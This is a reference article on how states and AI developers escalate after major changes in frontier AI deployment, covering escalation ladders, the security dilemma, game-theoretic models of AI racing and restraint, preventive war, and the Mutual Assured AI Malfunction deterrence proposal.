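# How states and AI developers escalate after a major change in frontier AI deployment

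## What escalation means when the trigger is a new AI deployment

Escalation is the process by which responses to a large change in which frontier AI models are available, and to whom, become more severe or spread to new fields and new parties. These responses can include official warnings, trade measures, lawsuits and bans on chip sales. In the worst case that strategists discuss, one state sabotages or bombs another's data centres. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A small number of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, and *AI developer* here means a company of that kind. Governments care about what these companies release partly because a model that writes good software can also search other people's software for security flaws, and partly because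 an economy may come to depend on models that somebody abroad can switch off.

Strategists developed much of the vocabulary of escalation during the Cold War, with two nuclear superpowers in mind. It is still useful but needs adjusting when the first move is a product launch.

### The event and the parties

A *deployment shift* is a change in who can use what level of AI capability, and it comes in five forms. Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software faster than any human team. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the hardware can then run it, and nobody can recall it. In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to selected users, such as its own country's banks and security agencies. In a withdrawal, the developer or its government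 removes access from people who already had it. In a theft, an intruder steals the weights. In distillation, a rival puts a large number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers, which reproduces some of the original's abilities without a break-in.

Each form gives other parties something different to react to. A foreign government gains little by demanding the return of an openly released model. After a restricted release, rivals know that a capability exists but have to guess how large it is. The victim of a theft may not discover it until months later, and its response will then seem unprovoked.

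Governments act both as rivals of other states and as regulators of companies at home. AI developers decide on most deployments, and they respond to governments and to one another by closing accounts, suing or changing what they publish. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and cloud companies control the chips and computing power that developers need. Third countries host data centres, make parts of the chip supply chain or buy models from both sides, and measures aimed at a rival often affect them first. The classic theory of escalation deals almost only with states. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats companies as players too. Two of its contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, and they argue that companies would have commercial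 reasons to join.

A *domain* is the field in which a party acts. The most important domains here are economic (trade, investment, supply), legal (laws, orders, investigations, lawsuits) and technical (access to models, networks and machines). Armed force is another domain, and the most extreme.

### Thresholds

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), written by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The study deals with military confrontation but says that trade disputes can escalate too. Under its definition, escalation depends on what participants perceive. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and damage than any later air raid, including the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, yet leaders on both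 sides took Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

Because thresholds are subjective, one side can cross the other's without realizing it. In RAND's example, planners of NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the choice as a major escalation. RAND calls this inadvertent escalation, in which a party acts deliberately but does not intend to escalate. Accidental escalation results from error, such as bombing the wrong target. Deliberate escalation is mainly meant to gain an advantage (or avoid defeat) or to send a signal, and a single measure can do both.

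The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies who cannot negotiate settle on limits that both can recognise without discussion, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear weapons and all others. AI offers few such limits. Chip speeds and model test scores have no natural stopping point, so governments have to choose limits and announce them, and rivals may not accept them. Governments also do not always know in advance what would make them escalate. RAND observed that, after decades of study, American analysts still could not predict how Washington would react to the destruction of its satellites, and that the leaders themselves might not know until it happened. The same is probably true of the theft of a frontier model.

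Escalation can also be vertical or horizontal. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, as when a state moves from conventional to nuclear weapons. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict to new places. In a dispute over chips, extending a ban to more types of chip would be vertical escalation, and extending it to buyers in third countries would be horizontal. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), broadens horizontal escalation to include shifts in time and domain as well as place.

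The *cross-domain response*, in which a party responds in a different field from the provocation, matters most for AI. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines the corresponding threat as one that uses one type of action to discourage another, such as economic sanctions in reply to a cyber attack. Often a party responds this way because it cannot respond in kind. A country that makes no advanced chips cannot answer a chip ban with its own, but if it refines most of the world's supply of some mineral, restricting that mineral is the obvious response. RAND describes the weaker side's position as an escalation dilemma, because it must either leave the step unanswered or cross some other threshold and accept the consequences.

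### Why a ladder fits badly

The best-known model of escalation is the ladder that nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out in *On Escalation* (1965), with 44 rungs in seven groups. The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously (The Harvard Crimson, 1965), and the highest is "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Kahn called the ladder a scenario generator, and according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), he did not intend it as a rigid template for every crisis.

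The rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder show how awkward it is to rank unlike things. Political, economic and diplomatic gestures are on rung 2. "Legal" harassment, meaning hostile acts within the limits of international law, is on rung 7, one above a significant military mobilisation. A "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade is on rung 20, well above a large conventional war on rung 12. Kahn placed the embargo so high because it keeps doing harm, whereas a battle ends. That placement is debatable, and the question of order matters a good deal for AI because a tariff, a subpoena and a chip ban would all fall on a few low rungs with no agreed order among them. More than half of the ladder involves some use of nuclear weapons.

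RAND makes two objections to the ladder metaphor. First, a ladder is linear, but a conflict can grow in many directions, and opponents and onlookers may disagree about which of two dissimilar steps is more extreme. Second, "you cannot fall up a ladder." Climbing takes effort, whereas escalation can happen unintentionally and is usually easier than de-escalation. RAND prefers the image of crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

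New technology makes the ranking even harder. Manzo, in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, found that the US government and its potential adversaries had no shared framework for placing cyber attacks and attacks on satellites on an accepted escalation ladder. He proposed judging such attacks by their real-world effects, whatever domain they start in. This is sensible for an attack that shuts down a power station, but it helps less with the withdrawal of an AI model, whose effects depend on how many firms had built on it and how quickly they can switch.

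Kahn used the term compound escalation for retaliation in a completely different theatre, which keeps each act fairly low on the ladder while the overall level of escalation rises. Two governments that retaliate against each other with chip rules, mineral licences and company investigations could reach a serious confrontation this way without either taking a step that looks dramatic on its own.

### When a precaution looks like a threat

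A step meant as defensive can still alarm everyone else. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. A person can put bars on the windows without frightening anyone except burglars, but many measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. The British saw Germany's new fleet as a threat and often overlooked that their own navy threatened Germany.

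Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI does poorly on the second condition because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, its civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. For example, the developer of the model that finds software flaws restricts it to banks and security agencies at home so that they can repair their systems first. This is a reasonable precaution, but a rival government sees a foreign power with a private list of flaws in everyone's software, including the rival's own.

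How strongly a government reacts depends on how exposed it feels. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until a troublemaker had shown its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not and so interfered early. Karl Mueller argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever the technology can really do. AGI here means AI that matches people at most economically or militarily important mental work. In the same volume, James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If Fearon is right, a government that fears such a strike is mistaken, but it may still act on the fear. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, quotes Kahn's advice from 1960 that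 a state should not make its enemy feel any more insecure than necessary, in case the enemy takes drastic measures to end the anxiety.

### Four stages

There is no accepted escalation ladder to borrow, so this reference uses its own rough grouping to compare cases. The table sorts responses by what the responding party does, and its entries are illustrations.

| Stage | Economic | Legal | Technical |
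|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and warn | A ministry reviews its industry's dependence on foreign models; officials threaten tariffs | A parliament holds hearings; a regulator asks a developer for documents | A state laboratory tests the new model; a cyber agency issues an alert |
| Withhold what one supplies | A country stops selling chips or minerals to the rival | A government puts a product under export control, so that sellers need a licence | A developer closes accounts in the rival's country; a cloud company ends the rental of chips |
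| Impose costs on the rival or on third parties | Tariffs on unrelated goods; sanctions on foreign firms that keep trading with the rival | Fines, lawsuits, a ban on the rival's models | Intrusion into the rival's networks to steal or copy its model |
| Disable by sabotage or force | A blockade of chip shipments | An order that seizes a data centre or shuts a developer down | A cyber attack that ruins a training run; a strike on a data centre |

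The second and third stages differ in whose property or business the measure affects. At the second, a state restricts its own, for example by refusing to sell its chips, while at the third it interferes in someone else's, for example by punishing a third country's firm for selling chips. Many real rules do both. A later stage is not always more harmful, since a mineral ban at stage two can hurt far more than a fine at stage three. Parties may skip stages, act at several together or stop at the first. The fourth stage is mostly theoretical and appears chiefly in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. A response can also be a new deployment shift itself, as a theft or a withdrawal is, and the other side may then respond to it.

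A government that responds to a rival's new model by speeding up its own programme takes nothing from anyone and breaks no rule, so this common response does not fit in the table. RAND left arms races out of its study on the grounds that they usually run over long periods, with ample time for deliberate, centralised decisions. AI development may not meet either condition, because several private companies make many of the decisions and work to short schedules. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

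Racing can still provoke rivals. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, by Glaser, takes up Jervis's spiral model, in which states that seek only security can end up in competition. Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed makes matters worse. Kreps thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the main danger, because rivals misjudge one another during it, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Brundage seems to have the stronger case on this point, because Kreps's argument needs the race to be open as well as fast, and competitors have good reason to hide what they have.

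### Reading a real episode

A measure that follows a deployment did not necessarily answer it. To judge a case, one needs to establish seven things.

- The trigger: which deployment shift came first, and when the responding party learned of it. For a theft the two dates may lie far apart.
- The actor. "Washington" or "Beijing" is rarely precise enough, since a ministry, a court, a legislature and a company have different powers and motives.
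- The domain of the response, set against the domain of the trigger, which shows whether the reply crossed from one field into another.
- The stage, from the table above.
- The delay. A complicated rule that appears within days of a release was probably in draft beforehand, and a gap of many months leaves room for other events. Timing by itself proves little in either direction.
- The reason that the actor stated. This counts as evidence, but parties also escalate in order to signal, so a public justification is partly a message to the opponent. An actor may likewise have grounds for naming a neutral reason when the real one is the rival's new model.
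- Other possible causes, such as an election, an older trade quarrel, commercial rivalry or a timetable fixed by law. The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public arrival of chatbots cannot explain how those controls began.

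## Game-theoretic models of racing and restraint

A government may also respond by speeding up its own AI programme, which has no stage in the table above but which theorists have studied closely. Game theory describes a conflict by its players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of moves. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. It can still be bad for everyone, and the standard worry about AI is an equilibrium in which all sides neglect safety.

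Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the outcome depends on the teams' research capability, their enmity and what they know about one another. Enmity makes teams less careful, and knowing more about one another can too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, summarise this finding as a hazard of knowing too much about a rival's progress. Teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level, because a small saving on safety may then decide the race.

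### RAND's two-country game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the 2016 model leaves out the incentives that make players invest in a race. Their own game, written for RAND, starts from those incentives. Two countries choose, once and at the same time, between a *baseline* pace and an *accelerated* one that moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that stayed at baseline is first with probability x, which lies between 0 and one half. The lower x is, the more accelerating improves a country's odds.

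If either country accelerates, each loses c, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. This loss covers an AI that escapes control, misuse of AI to build weapons, and instability that leads to war between great powers. It is no larger if both countries accelerate.

The table gives one country's expected payoff for each pair of choices, first in general form and then for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

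| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | Example | If c = 1 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8.4 − c | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.6 − c | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c | 5 | 2 |

If the rival stays at baseline, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating, which is the second row minus the first. If the rival accelerates, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, which is the difference between the last two rows. The term c drops out because the country bears it either way. This second gain is positive whenever A exceeds B, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, however large c is.

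So c matters only against a cautious rival. The game changes type at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 in the example.

When c is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. With c = 1, both accelerate and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each by holding back. Their chances of being first are still even, so racing only adds a cost. When c is above 2.4, they are in a coordination game. With c = 4, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 4.4 instead of 6, so mutual caution is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, at 2 each, because a country that held back alone would get −0.4. When c is exactly 2.4, a country facing a cautious rival is indifferent between accelerating and holding back.

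The trust that restraint requires also depends on the payoffs. If a country puts the chance that its rival will hold back at q, accelerating gains it 2.4 − qc on average, so restraint is the better choice only when q is greater than 2.4/c. The country must therefore be more than 60 per cent confident in its rival's restraint if c = 4, but only more than 10 per cent confident if c = 24. This fits the emphasis that Abraham and colleagues place on verification. Roussel and colleagues report that several other theorists describe the AI race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's terms, those theorists believe that c is above the threshold, and the dispute is about how dangerous haste would be.

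Policy can also move the threshold. Raising B from 2 to 6, for instance by promising the loser access to the technology, halves the threshold to 1.2. If the loser expects to get nothing, the threshold rises to 3. On this logic, a chip ban would give a rival more reason to race if the rival took it to mean permanent exclusion.

### Many rounds

Countries revise their programmes as they learn, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p and play continues. Otherwise, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs in the table. In every round without AGI, they receive interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both stay at baseline, and D each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

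Take the case in which each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is the one-shot gain from accelerating, which counts for less when AGI is unlikely in any one round. The right side is what caution earns per round before AGI arrives, minus what acceleration earns. With p = 0.9 and c = 4, the left side is about −0.18, so mutual caution, which was stable in the one-shot game, breaks down once acceleration earns over 0.18 more per round than caution. A small commercial advantage, collected over many rounds, can outweigh a catastrophe in which each side would lose 4. This case deserves more attention than the RAND study gives it, because companies that release better models sooner often earn more.

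Restraint has better prospects when countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats therefore improves its odds for only one round. If interim returns do not depend on what either country does, RAND's condition for restraint reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With p = 0.9, the threshold falls from 2.4 to 0.24, so restraint can last even in the example with c = 1. With p = 0.5, the threshold is 1.2, and the same two countries race. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI may arrive in the next round, and it always depends on each side noticing a breach within one round. It also requires an open-ended game. If both countries in a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason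 to do so in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

### Adding sabotage and pre-emption

In RAND's game, a country can speed up its own AI development but cannot interfere with its rival's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Played once, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

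Root then extends the game in steps. One step adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and another adds the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Both strengthen the incentive to compete and make the situation less stable, because a state that may soon be defenceless has little reason to wait, and no promise from its rival can fully reassure it. The last step adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation. Cooperation becomes possible only at this step, through joint efforts to prevent the technology from spreading.

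Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model but can help in the game of Abraham and colleagues. Both results can hold. Under the Folk Theorem, the standard result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening later punishment, but they will not necessarily do so. Punishment also requires a rival that can still punish. Sabotage and wonder weapons threaten that ability, which may be why repetition does not help Root's players.

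*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff and concludes that the prospect of greater damage deters a nuclear first strike but not AGI deployment. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if the attempt fails, and I is a loss the attacker bears either way. With π = 0.5 and I = 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the required prize from 12 to 102. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the threshold for deploying does not depend on D, because a player that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

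The size of the catastrophe, c, also drops out of RAND's algebra when the rival is already accelerating, even though RAND's threshold of 2.4 exists only because c matters. A worse catastrophe gives a country more reason to hold back only if it can expect its rival to hold back in return.

### Companies that choose their own speed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

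The model has two firms, each of which can set its speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional readiness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which the disaster occurs) may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally.

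The economists compare racing at all times with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold move forward with it at speed g, and a leader may slow down to let its rival catch up. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which permanent racing would be worth the same as under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two level firms pacing forever. Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

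Each cutoff is based on comparing the danger with a different loss. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's advance continues to reduce its profits at the full rate. Between the cutoffs, the firms therefore slow down together or not at all, as in RAND's coordination game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep the firms racing, even though both would prefer that both slow down.

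The highest range has no counterpart in RAND's game, where racing is always an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced of the two firms, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. If the hazard is large enough, that temporary safety is worth the lost lead. In RAND's game, a country that holds back alone averts no harm. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits an accident inside the leading laboratory well, but it fits misuse less well, because a follower's model may also be capable enough to be dangerous.

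Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to support, because a firm that is already close to safe gains little by running ahead. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller risks are enough to support pacing.

The model's most useful result for studying escalation is that a long delay between building an AI system and deploying it can make pacing fail. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag L, the firm can race in secret for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. When the hazard is low, pacing fails at any lag, and when it is high enough, pacing survives any lag. In between, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, which grows with the hazard. For a constant hazard and the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 (the discount rate) and g = 0.5, the model's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09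 time units at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, so a 50% increase in the hazard makes the maximum lag about seven times longer. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Their reasoning also suggests a problem for governments that respond only to public releases, because the lead already exists by then.

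*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that openness can have a drawback. It uses a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Trust is a firm's belief that its rival is rational. With low trust, both firms race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first do harm. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision to stop can wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. The equilibrium with early stopping returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

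This differs from the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose once and learn about a rival's position, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety they have to sacrifice to win. Firms in the later models can respond to a rival's conduct, which makes conditional restraint possible. Real monitoring would tend to reveal both, because an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has slowed down also learns how far ahead it is.

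### Unequal players

RAND's model assumes that the countries are identical, so it excludes cases in which only one would accelerate regardless of what the other does. Suppose that the United States has the payoffs used above, A = 10 and B = 2, while China values being first at 6 and being second at 3. With x = 0.2, the American threshold is still 2.4, but the Chinese threshold is 0.9. If c = 2, the United States accelerates whatever China does. China would hold back if the United States did, but accelerates because the United States does. An observer who saw both countries racing might conclude that both were determined to win. The same thing happens if the payoffs are equal and only one government believes that the danger is small.

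The example may resemble the real situation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and they advise Washington not to provoke such a race. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among the limits of their study. They also cite signs that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about spreading their use.

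Roussel and colleagues model two unequal states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe victory. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If the gap is small and they fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. Under a third set of conditions, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but need to trust each other, as in RAND's coordination game.

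In the remaining outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, and the Laggard uses the pause to catch up. This outcome cannot occur between equals. It is a serious problem for any proposal that the leading country slow down first. A stable pause is more likely when the winner gains less, which matches the effect of raising B in RAND's game. Confidence that superintelligence is achievable encourages racing.

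The paper argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, but this conclusion warrants some caution. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The 15 per cent figure is the authors' reading of surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. They also assume that a pause is complete and carries no catastrophic risk of its own, which makes pausing look better than it otherwise would.

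Some experimental evidence suggests that the player who is behind takes the risks. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Raising the private risk of unsafe choices had a weaker effect. The estimates for the higher-risk versions point towards greater safety, but all of them lie within one and a half standard errors of zero and could be due to chance. Such experiments are far from RAND's assumptions. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move always earns more in the current round, a prize of 100 goes to whichever company is ahead when the race ends, and each company's unsafe choices add to a risk that it bears alone. Players might well behave differently if they faced a shared catastrophe.

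### What the models leave out

The race models leave out most of the responses in the four-stage table. A government in RAND's game cannot warn, investigate, restrict chips or ban a product. A chip ban could appear only as a change in the model's parameters, perhaps as better odds for the country that imposes it. The target could then change its pace, but it could not cut off mineral supplies in return. Root's players can sabotage each other, which covers the extreme end of the range of responses. None of these models ranks measures from different domains, so they cannot solve the ordering problem in Kahn's ladder.

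RAND's prize is also a single event that ends the game. Releasing or withdrawing a frontier model shifts the balance without ending the competition, so Fudenberg and Koh's continuous race is a closer match. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all contests, when markets and institutions may also reward cooperation, such as shared safety tests.

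These models also oversimplify the role of companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their firms do. Fudenberg and Koh instead model firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, although Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. But a government and a developer can want different things. Suppose, in RAND's game with the original numbers, that a company enjoys the whole benefit of being first but suffers only a quarter of the catastrophe. Restraint against a cautious rival then makes sense for the company only if c exceeds 9.6, while for its government the threshold is 2.4. When c is between those values, the government has a reason to restrain its own developer, and the developer has a reason to resist. Much domestic conflict over AI could have this structure, and a model that treats the company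 and the state as a single player cannot represent it.

Models from 2025 and 2026 that include a regulator mostly leave out the rival state. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer of general-purpose technology and the specialists who adapt it invest in turn, under a minimum safety standard. The regulator sets that standard from outside the game and never reacts to the companies' choices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares minimum standards with subsidies, for a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build on it. When a rule forces the provider to invest more in safety, the firms that use its model may invest less, because the provider has already done part of the work. Both models are useful for designing rules within one country, but neither includes a foreign government that could take advantage of the delay the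 rules cause.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) addresses the international problem more directly. It proposes a voluntary regulator that would slow the race between AI laboratories by matching them with one another, and it acknowledges that national programmes in the United States and China could bypass the regulator. The paper argues that the two governments are unlikely to join forces against the scheme, because export controls, investment screening and Chinese countermeasures already make joint research between them nearly impossible. But a national programme can race without a foreign partner, and the paper leaves this problem open.

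## Preventive action and deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that expects to lose an AI race may attack its rival's programme while an attack still has a good chance of working. Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, calls this preventive attack, meaning action to weaken an adversary ahead of an expected or possible conflict, by armed force or related means such as cyberattack. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them. A preventive attacker fights because it expects to do worse later, whereas a pre-emptive attacker tries to strike before its enemy does. Pre-emptive war may be lawful, but merely preventive war usually is not.

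### Why a bargain can fail

War is wasteful, so two rational states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes do not. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell later showed that bargaining breaks down this way when power shifts far and fast enough.

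Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields a benefit of 1 in every period. Each state values next period's benefits at 0.9 times this period's, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A war gives the winner the prize permanently, and each side loses 1 from fighting. The state that is falling behind has a 0.5 chance of winning if it fights now, but only a 0.2 chance from the next period onwards.

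If the weakening state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, fighting next period will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and a rival that knows this will concede no more than 1. Even if the rival gives up the entire prize for the current period, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 4, so the weakening state attacks.

A war now is worth 4 to each side, less than the 5 each would get from a permanent equal split. But the rising state could not be trusted to keep to the split, because after the shift it could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from fighting. It would then leave its rival at most 3, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, less than the 4 it would get from war now.

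The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. With these numbers, and if the rising state concedes only what the weakening state could expect to get by fighting, war follows if the weakening state's chances of winning fall below about 0.43 in one period. If the same decline from 0.5 to 0.2 took ten periods, at 0.03 a period, the rising state could keep the peace throughout. In the first period it would need to concede only about two thirds of that period's prize.

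If a war cost more than 4, the weakening state would do better to take the whole prize for one period and nothing afterwards than to fight. A nuclear war would cost that much, which is why Fearon, in his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI gives little reason for preventive war between nuclear powers. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that greater wealth or better conventional weapons from AGI would not change this. For a disarming strike to work, thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, and the attacker could not realistically test them beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons elsewhere. Fearon expects more danger from mutual fear during an existing crisis than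 from a planned first strike.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with a superintelligence might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, they expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage such bids. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

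Sabotage would proceed in steps, from covert interference with a model's training to more open cyberattacks, and then to physical damage to data centres and their power supply. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney extends the steps to nuclear strikes and judges that China's willingness to act falls steeply as they become more severe.

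MAIM works only if rivals can see one another's progress, can disrupt it, and know roughly what the others will not tolerate. Defenders of the proposal think the first two conditions largely hold at present, because frontier training needs huge concentrations of computing power that rivals can watch and cripple. Because this may change, they also recommend that states preserve their mutual vulnerability, for instance by agreeing to keep computing power centralised and to disclose where it is and what it is used for.

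So MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his judgement).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent).
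- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which could lead to war. The estimate leaves out the most successful form of deterrence, in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage, so China never has to attack. The figures are one analyst's judgements and are more useful for identifying where people disagree than for forecasting.

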